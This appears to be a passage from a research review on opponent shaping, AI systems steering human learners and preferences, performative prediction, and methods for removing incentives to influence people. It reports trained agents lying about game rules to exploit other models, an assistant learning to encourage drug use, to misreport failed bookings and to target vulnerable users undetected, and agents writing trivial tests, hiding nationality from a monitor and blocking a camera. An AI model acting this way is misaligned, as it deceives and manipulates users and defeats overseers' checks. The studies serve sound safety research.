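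Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's apart from one extra factor, and that LOLA's has a similar form under a strong assumption about how the policy uses its parameters. They also prove that Advantage Alignment's term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so, unlike LOLA's, it doesn't push agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't help agents leave it once they have settled there.

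In experiments with small networks, Duque and colleagues obtained policies close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and results similar to LOQA's in the Coin Game. They also tested their agents in a seven-player harvesting game where apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, and the next best method scored 0.94.

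### Language models in social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each. All three games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled neutrally as A and B so that the models are less likely to recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously propose how much to keep, and if together they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

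The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values them at 1. Each player sends one free-form message before proposing a split, and both hands are revealed afterwards. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 a round each, while players who both claim everything average 27.5.

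The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each player maximises its own reward and ignores the other's learning. After training, every model in every game got the rewards that two greedy players would get. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models had done better before training, so the training had removed existing cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models reported their hands truthfully but then claimed all the coins.

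Adapting Advantage Alignment took two further changes. First, the players face older copies of themselves in about half of their games. Second, the researchers run several games with the same random draws and measure each result against the average of the others, so that lucky draws don't look like good play. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight seeds, again through low-rank adapters. In the table, the first player's score comes first:

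| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The greedy players and cooperators in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the greedy players for their own reward and the cooperators for the sum of both players' rewards.

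Advantage Alignment agents lose very little to greedy players. They also take more than their share from unconditional cooperators, which never retaliate. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy, so the averages combine two kinds of outcome. If the two greedy seeds scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

Simply instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the other two games. The researchers also removed parts of their method one at a time, with three seeds each. The scores are for agents playing themselves:

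| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping by random draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, all three games ended in greedy play. The two splitting games each also needed one of the other changes. The weight β had to suit the game, and the researchers chose 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three games, in the order of the columns. When β was too large, agents could increase the shaping term by doing badly themselves, presumably because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

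### Fixed models and learning opponents

The Advantage Alignment agent's weights are fixed during play. In one Trust-and-Split game, it punished a partner that had made a greedy proposal, then cooperated again once the partner did. Its behaviour changed within the context window, in response to earlier rounds described in its prompt.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed models, using ordinary reinforcement learning. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules. For example, the agent would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also with low reasoning effort, similar exploitation emerged after about 150 steps.

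These two models weren't learning, so this is exploitation but not opponent shaping. The agent found messages that misled them within a conversation, and their weights never changed. With more reasoning effort, either model might have noticed the false claim.

When the new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. The fixed agent steered the changes in the learner's weights by rewarding and punishing it within each game, as tit-for-tat does with a naive learner. Unlike ShapeLLM's shapers, the Advantage Alignment agent had not trained with the learner it steered, so this is better evidence that such steering can work on an unfamiliar opponent. However, the new learner was still a Qwen model of the same kind.

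Advantage Alignment uses the other player's advantages during training, so it requires access to that player's rewards. A developer has this access when it trains both players, but usually not when the other player belongs to someone else. Once trained, the agent no longer needs the other player's rewards. The method may also not transfer easily to other models. With the settings used for Qwen, all three runs on Olmo3 7B Instruct broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

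### A larger simulation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* tests Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy with more players. The agents are small neural networks, not language models. Over 100 simulated years, five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors choose which companies to fund. The yearly chance of each type of harmful climate event is

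P = P₀ + μt / (1 + λU)

where t is the year, U is the companies' total spending on mitigation so far, and λ is how much each dollar helps. P₀ and μ set the initial risk and how fast it grows.

A dilemma arises only for intermediate values of λ. If λ is very low, mitigation isn't worth the cost even for the group, and if λ is high enough, each company mitigates out of self-interest. The researchers proved this for a simplified version of the simulation. At the original value of λ, even very large rewards for supporting green companies hardly changed the outcome, so the researchers multiplied λ by 70. The experiment therefore tests the learning algorithm in a deliberately constructed dilemma, and its results don't translate directly into climate policy.

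Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth, ahead of PPO agents with and without green incentives. Its companies spent less on mitigation but reached the same final climate risk, because they spent when the risk was rising and shared the cost. Training PPO agents on the sum of everyone's rewards worked with up to two companies and two investors but not with more. Advantage Alignment still found the same solution with up to ten agents.

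All the companies shared one set of weights, all the investors shared another, and both sets trained together. The PPO agents had separate weights because sharing made them perform worse. The experiment shows that a designer can get its own agents to coordinate, but it didn't include an outsider that might exploit them or a company that learned by a different rule.

The researchers' explanation for the cooperation also depends less on steering than one might expect. The agents estimate their advantages with a critic, a network that predicts future rewards. While the agents are improving, the critic's predictions lag behind, so results tend to be better than predicted and past advantages are positive on average. The added term then favours actions that benefit the other agents, however those agents have behaved. Early in training, Advantage Alignment therefore resembles training on summed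 rewards, but this bias fades as the critic catches up.

This lag can't explain why Piche and colleagues' language models cooperate, because their method has no critic. It compares each game with others that had the same random draws, so the advantages in each group average to zero.

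## What follows when the modelled learner is a person?

Nobody can read a person's parameters, differentiate through their learning or reset them to an earlier state. To shape a person with the methods described so far, a designer needs a learner model, which predicts how the person will change in response to experience. The system trains against this model and then meets the real person. What shapers achieved against artificial learners carries over only if three conditions hold:

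- The learner model represents lasting change. If it predicts only how someone reacts to the latest message, a system can learn to get better reactions from it, but not to change how the person will react in future.
- Training credits the system for what happens after the change. A system rewarded only for the current click has no incentive to cause a change that pays off later, though it may still cause one by accident.
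- The model is accurate where the optimiser pushes it. Training searches for inputs with unusually good results, and the model's data may barely cover those inputs.

None of these conditions requires gradients. A system can differentiate through the learner model, as LOLA does, or use the model as a simulator for reinforcement learning, much as M-FOS trains against opponents it can reset.

### Choices in the laboratory

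Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversaries against models of human learners and then tested the adversaries' strategies on people. They fitted a small recurrent network to people's choices in an experiment and froze its weights. Its internal state still changed after every choice and reward, so it could represent someone learning during a session. A separate agent, the adversary, used reinforcement learning to learn which rewards or stimuli to give the network. The network was differentiable, but the adversary did not use its gradients.

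When a real participant played, the network took in the participant's choices and no longer made its own. The adversary used the network's internal state as an estimate of what the participant had learned.

In one experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues had participants repeatedly choose between two squares, showing a smiling face when they earned a reward and a sad face when they didn't. Before each choice, an adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while steering people towards one of them, the target. The researchers trained a network to model human choices using published data from 484 people, then tested the adversary on 157 others. These participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network. Measured from an even split, about three quarters of the effect carried over to people. The experiment had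 no comparison group with randomly placed rewards, so the even split is an assumed baseline.

The adversary rewarded the target square several times in a row at the start, and occasionally after that. It assigned the other square's rewards to trials in which it expected the participant to choose the target, so participants rarely saw them. Both squares were assigned the same number of rewards.

A second adversary, trained against a Q-learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary therefore lost most of its effect when its model of the learner was plausible but wrong.

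The same method worked in a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a participant received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries against the same learner model, one to maximise its own earnings and the other to equalise the two players' earnings. The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, repaid generously to gain their trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or the random player.

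The selfish adversary treated people much as M-FOS and COALA-PG treated naive learners. The fair adversary shows that whether people lost out depended on the adversary's objective, not on its model of the learner.

In the third experiment, the adversary couldn't observe its participants. Participants had to press a key when a common stimulus appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary chose only which of the 350 trials would show the rare stimulus. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

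In all three tasks, the adversary's reward covered the whole session, so training credited it for choices made after people had learned something. The human tests also checked the learner model under the adversary's own strategy. But the tasks show influence only within a session, so they don't show whether the participants' habits or preferences changed afterwards.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later studied adversarial rewards in the two-choice and key-pressing tasks using networks with only four hidden units, small enough to search for fixed points. A fixed point is a preference at which the network settles if the same event keeps recurring. Under adversarial rewards, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, or from 44% to 75% in choice probability. They conclude that the adversaries reshaped people's decision process as a whole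 instead of manipulating one choice at a time. This conclusion may go too far, because a network fitted to data from a different reward schedule can end up with different fixed points even if people learn in the same way.

They also found that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options. An auditor could use such measurements to detect steering, but an operator could also use them to find the people who are easiest to steer.

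### A partner who changes strategy

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to influence people, without using a simulator for the training. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings to estimate which actions lead to high rewards later. Their recordings showed pairs of people cooking and delivering soup in a simplified version of the game *Overcooked*.

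The agent learned a way to influence its partner that none of the recorded players had used. Some players had left a plate on a counter, and some had picked up a nearby plate. By combining these events, the agent learned to put a plate next to its partner so that the partner would serve the soup.

Hong and colleagues added a network that estimates a partner's current strategy from recent play, so that the agent could influence that strategy as well as the partner's next action. They tested this version in kitchens where tomato soup was worth twice as much as any other soup. If the partner headed for the onions, the agent blocked the way until the partner switched to tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

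Ten people took part in the tests, with 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. Agents that took the partner's recent behaviour into account earned much more than those that did not. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents did about equally well, so the advantage depended on partners who could change. Rewards were also higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence of influence because players have to cook a soup before they can deliver one.

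The training method helps with the accuracy condition by lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings, which discourages the agent from relying on predictions it has no data for. The lasting-change condition holds only in a limited sense, since the partner's strategy has to last only until the end of a short game.

### Recommenders and preferences

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user and may interact with the same person for years. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a recommender trained to maximise engagement would change what its users prefer.

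Carroll and colleagues represented a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list x, with engagement equal to their dot product, uᵀx. After each recommendation, the simulated users' preferences shifted towards those they expected to be easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built this incentive into the simulation.

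Their learner model was a neural network trained on 7,500 sequences of ten recommendations. The researchers gave it the rule that connects preferences to choices, but it had to infer the preferences and how they would change from only the items shown and chosen. They then used PPO to train a recommender inside this model and, for comparison, trained others directly on the simulated users.

The table shows total engagement with the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences. The last row uses the preferences that users would have developed with random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender:

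| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender, trained on the users | Long-term recommender, trained in the learner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.40 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | −1.24 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | −1.83 |

The long-term recommenders produced more engagement, but mostly with items that their users would not originally have wanted. The first row alone would not show this, because engagement under the new preferences would look good even if a recommender had completely replaced a user's original ones. Similarly, the copying agent's loss stayed at zero however far the other agent moved it. The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to shape future preferences, but it still moved users in the same direction, less strongly.

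The learner model was least reliable for the recommenders that shifted preferences most. For the recommender in the last column, it estimated the bottom figure as 1.48 instead of −1.83, getting even the sign wrong. Its total across all three measures was 3.81 too high for this recommender, but off by only 0.37 for another that the researchers had penalised for shifting preferences. The model ranked the two correctly, which may be enough to choose between recommenders, but it would have understated how much harm the worse one did.

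The experiment shows that the incentive can exist and that a system can learn to act on it from ordinary interaction data. But all the users were simulated, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders change preferences in this way. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured this.

### Language models and simulated users

A developer can also have one language model play the user while training another as the assistant. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used this set-up to study the effects of training an assistant on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeatedly collected rated conversations and updated the assistant to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

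The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Its simulated users discussed personal problems, booked travel, sought advice about risky behaviour or asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them. When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Larger models from the Gemma family developed similar behaviour.

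In another experiment, only 2% of users seeking help with personal problems would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this assistant from the original model.

These simulated users don't learn across conversations, because the language model that plays them has fixed weights and every conversation starts with a new user. In the advice scenario, a user could act on the advice, enjoy the result and give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The assistant was rewarded for influencing a decision, but not for changing the person in a way that would carry over to later conversations. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly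 more harmful.

Williams and colleagues didn't test their assistants on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They chose which simulated users would reward harmful replies and wrote the instructions accordingly, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. But they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were correct.

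Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulated users for a more benign purpose. An assistant that learns only from ratings of its next reply has little reason to ask a clarifying question, since the benefit comes later. Wu and colleagues therefore scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue:

score of a reply = average, over simulated continuations, of (task success − length penalty + judged engagement)

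GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a fixed goal and instructions to behave like a typical person. The assistant, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned from scores given to its replies, through reinforcement learning and related methods. Scoring replies by looking one to three turns ahead generally worked better than scoring only the immediate reply. The best trained version solved 16.5% of maths problems, up from 12.5% for a model instructed to ask questions, and its pass rate on coding problems was 13%, up from 11%.

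They also had 201 people write documents with either this assistant or a conventional one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time. The simulated user was therefore accurate enough for the training to help real people. But it could not learn from one conversation to the next, so the score would not reflect whether a user gradually became better at writing requests or came to depend on the assistant.

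Researchers now study simulators of this kind in their own right, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). A simulator used to test opponent shaping would have to match both what people write in the next message and how they change between conversations.

### Training methods and deployed systems

The studies differ in how they trained the system and in how much change they could represent:

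| Study | Training method | Change represented | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Reinforcement learning inside a frozen network | Learning during one session | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Offline reinforcement learning from recordings | Change of strategy during one game | Yes, ten people |
| Carroll and colleagues | Reinforcement learning inside a preference model | Preference shifts across recommendations | No |
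| Williams and colleagues | Repeated updates from simulated ratings | Reactions within one conversation | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and related methods with a simulated user | Reactions within one conversation | Yes, 201 people |

None of them differentiated through the learner model to train the system. Balaguer and colleagues did so for the agent that divided money among participants, but used that agent only in an experiment. There is no public record of a deployed system trained by differentiating through a model of human learning.

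This is only limited reassurance, because shaping doesn't require those derivatives. It doesn't require a learner model either if the system trains on real users, since each new user is another learner the platform can experiment on. Real people also change in lasting ways, and training on them avoids simulator errors that could mislead the optimiser. The remaining condition is that training credits the platform for what happens after users change. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube and Meta are among the companies that have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and optimising for long-term engagement was a growing trend in 2022. A recommender trained this way could have an incentive to shape its users even if no developer intended it.

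### Legitimate influence

Some systems are useful precisely because they change people. A tutor, for example, has to plan for how a pupil will learn. Suppose a pupil can solve 40% of problems alone. If the tutor gives hints, the pupil's chance of solving each problem starts at 40% and rises by 5 percentage points after every exercise. If the tutor gives the answers, the pupil gets every exercise right but learns nothing. The following results are for ten exercises and then an exam without help:

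| | Exercises solved, on average | Chance of solving each exam problem |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 4 out of 10 | 40% |
| Tutor gives answers | 10 out of 10 | 40% |
| Tutor gives hints | 6.25 out of 10 | 90% |

A tutor rewarded only for exercise marks will give answers. If exam problems count as much as exercises, hints are the better choice when the exam has at least eight problems. Like a manipulative system, the tutor needs an accurate model of the learner and must be rewarded for later results.

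*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for asking when an AI system's influence on a person is legitimate. In this framework, a person's state θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can change θ, so a person may judge the same action differently before and after the system has influenced them.

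In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates it at +100. If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, showing conspiracy theories for T steps gives a total of

−100 + 100(T − 1)

This is positive from three steps onwards, so a system with a long enough horizon will convert Bob against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who can change from one reward function to another but can't change back. If the achievable long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon always has an incentive to cause the change.

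Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can also make a system worse. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses trust later, and a recommender that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. A similarly short-sighted tutor gives away the answers.

The problem is therefore whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
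|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores the person's earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives no weight to better preferences that the system could help someone develop |
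| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, with no regard for the future | Can still lead to influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make the moral choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

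Some work treats the usual way of training language models on human feedback as close to the final-reward objective, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. This may explain why such training can reward flattery and persuasion.

Even scoring everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence. In another of their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that serves this wish will encourage him to become one, even though he will hate being one.

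The last objective in the table is their own proposal. It compares the system's policy π with a policy of doing nothing. If EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged in state θ, influence is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every state θ the person could reach

Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one that no other policy beats in some states without doing worse in others.

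This rule protects Bob, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theories. In the tutoring example, the rule allows both kinds of tutor, because a pupil who cares only about exercise marks does better with either of them than with no tutor, and a pupil who cares only about the exam does at least as well. But the first pupil would prefer answers and the second would prefer hints, so the rule does not determine which tutor to build. It also forbids any influence that even one possible state of the person would object to. If the pupil could come to find hints so frustrating that having no tutor would be better, the rule would forbid hints, however much the pupil might benefit.

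Carroll and colleagues also observe that our intuitions depend on details the mathematics leaves out. If we replace conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob hates at first and later values, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would now approve of the influence. We can't always judge from the reward functions alone whether influence is legitimate. It may also matter whether the system deceived the person and whether the person asked to be changed.

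However, a request doesn't always determine what the assistant should do. In their opening example, Alice wants to be healthier and asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, and the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

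## Can a designer keep the prediction and remove the steering?

A designer can keep LOLA's prediction and remove its incentive to steer by adding a stop-gradient, which turns LOLA into LookAhead. This stops the overshooting but usually also eliminates the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Designers of ordinary predictive models face the same choice when people react to the predictions.

### Predictions that change their own data

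Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose deployment changes the data they later meet. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

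PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters affect both the loss ℓ and the data, so the gradient has two terms. If p(z; θ) is the probability of z under D(θ), they are:

- fitting term: average of ∇ℓ(z; θ)
- shift term: average of ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)

The fitting term improves the model's predictions of the data as they are. The shift term, which has the form of a policy gradient, rewards the model for making the data easier to predict, much as LOLA's shaping term rewards an agent for changing its opponent.

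When data shift, developers usually retrain the model. Each round treats the latest data as fixed and so ignores the shift term. If retraining converges, it reaches a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adds the shift term to reach the optimum. Its method, performative gradient descent, starts with a few rounds of ordinary retraining, then compares recent deployments to estimate how the data change with θ. The developer must know the general form of the distribution, such as a normal curve, but doesn't need to know why people react as they do.

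Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends on the forecast. For one kind of coin, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the actual probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The other kind is the mirror image. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both set to 0.2, this gives:

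| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates because a more biased coin is easier to predict. More generally, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rules nearly remove the difference. The paper proves that no scoring rule can do this with more than two outcomes.

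The stable model's forecast is accurate, but it still moves the coin by 5 of the 6.7 percentage points, so ignoring the shift term removes only a quarter of the influence in this example. The rest is a side effect of publishing any informative forecast.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Izzo and colleagues give a simple example outside those conditions, in which retraining by gradient steps settles at twice the optimal parameter and full retraining swings between two extremes forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to stability, however the data react. Sublinear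 regret means that the algorithm's average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model on the same data.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in general, stability and optimality do not imply each other. Stability is much easier to check, because a developer can retrain a model on the data it produced and see whether it changes. Proving a model optimal means comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data it would produce.

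A stable forecast can still be harmful. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever a trusted forecaster predicts that their bank will fail. Either forecast, that the bank will fail or that it will survive, then comes true once published. Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* explains that a forecaster with a stop-gradient does not optimise which of these self-confirming forecasts it makes. That is safer than choosing one to serve a bad objective, but whether the bank fails then depends on where training started.

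The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but people who learn are still affected by earlier models. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends performative gradient descent to populations that adapt over several deployments. This brings the method closer to opponent shaping, because it accounts for how the current model affects the data at later deployments.

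### Steering by selection

A stop-gradient works only if training has no other way to credit the system for its influence. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients can restore that credit, because they reward a prediction according to the score it receives after it has affected the world. Q-learning can do the same. Agents trained with M-FOS had already learned to shape others without differentiating through their updates.

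An outer loop that chooses among learners can also bring back credit for steering, even if every learner is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

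Krueger and colleagues designed two unit tests, environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training exposes. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next reward by 1. The agents have a discount factor of zero, so their own updates ignore the next reward. An agent passes the test if it defects, because cooperating would give up reward now to improve its future situation.

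In the other test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a worse prediction now makes the next round easier.

Learners almost always passed both tests without the outer loop, but with population-based training and the same rewards and losses, they often failed. Failures were especially common in large populations with short intervals between selections.

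Agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a short interval isn't necessarily safer, even though selection then depends on less of the future. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a high reward when selection takes place.

They ran two further experiments to separate this effect from that of a longer horizon. When the outer loop was a policy gradient on total reward, agents cooperated only if the total covered more than one step. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero had no outer loop, yet 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. In those runs, the agent's current and previous moves were usually the same, which distorted its estimates of each move's value. Without specially chosen starting conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

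Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that if a learner improves the future of one copy, another learner benefits. This reduced cooperation to close to the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning runs became mostly cooperative. But with ten learners and selection after every step, agents cooperated up to 20% of the time.

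Context swapping failed in a larger test, in which Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever it showed them and used the service more if they liked it. Population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy, made them more accurate, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, those trained this way caused more change than ordinarily trained ones only above 60% accuracy, so a weak recommender might pass a test that a stronger one would fail. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because users in different copies of the simulation become less alike, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next.

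A developer can create the same selection pressure by choosing among trained models. Suppose a company trains several recommenders to predict only the next click, then keeps whichever has the most active users after three months. That choice can favour a recommender that happened to make its users easier to please. The search over fixed values of x in the copying game rewarded steering in the same way.

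### Removing a causal path from the score

Selection can't favour steering if steering doesn't improve the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore change what the score counts. They call a part of the environment delicate if its desirable values are hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. If z is the delicate part, an action a receives the score

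score(a) = total reward from a, calculated as if z had developed under a default action

An action can still earn reward through its other effects, but not by changing z.

In their small demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. When the person's position counts as delicate, the agent takes the long path and earns 1. It still responds to the person's actual position, so if the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short path.

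Farquhar and colleagues also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate and changed the score by which population-based training selected recommenders. They calculated the score in three ways: as if interests had stayed at their initial values, as if interests had developed under random recommendations, and as if each user's favourite topic had become slightly more attractive at every step. Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time.

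The simulated users' interests still drifted, because they came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. The method removes the incentive to influence people, so it protects them only if the influence that remains is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property "stability" (unrelated to performative stability) and say it is hard to prove.

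To calculate the score, the designer also has to predict how the delicate state would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone can't supply this prediction for effects that last beyond one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. For a person, that means a learner model that is accurate under the default policy, which is probably easier to build than one that is accurate under whatever unusual policy training produces.

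The designer must still decide which influence to stop rewarding. If a tutor's score treats the pupil's knowledge as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for what the pupil learns from its hints, so it will give the pupil the answers instead.

### Shortening the time span

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove credit for all later rewards, whatever path leads to them. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

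immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only if the overseer expects them to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no later state or reward.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards:

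- **Coding:** A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests.
- **Loans:** A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, whereas the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not detect.
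- **Blocks:** In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. The ordinary agent blocked a camera with a block so that it could score twice.

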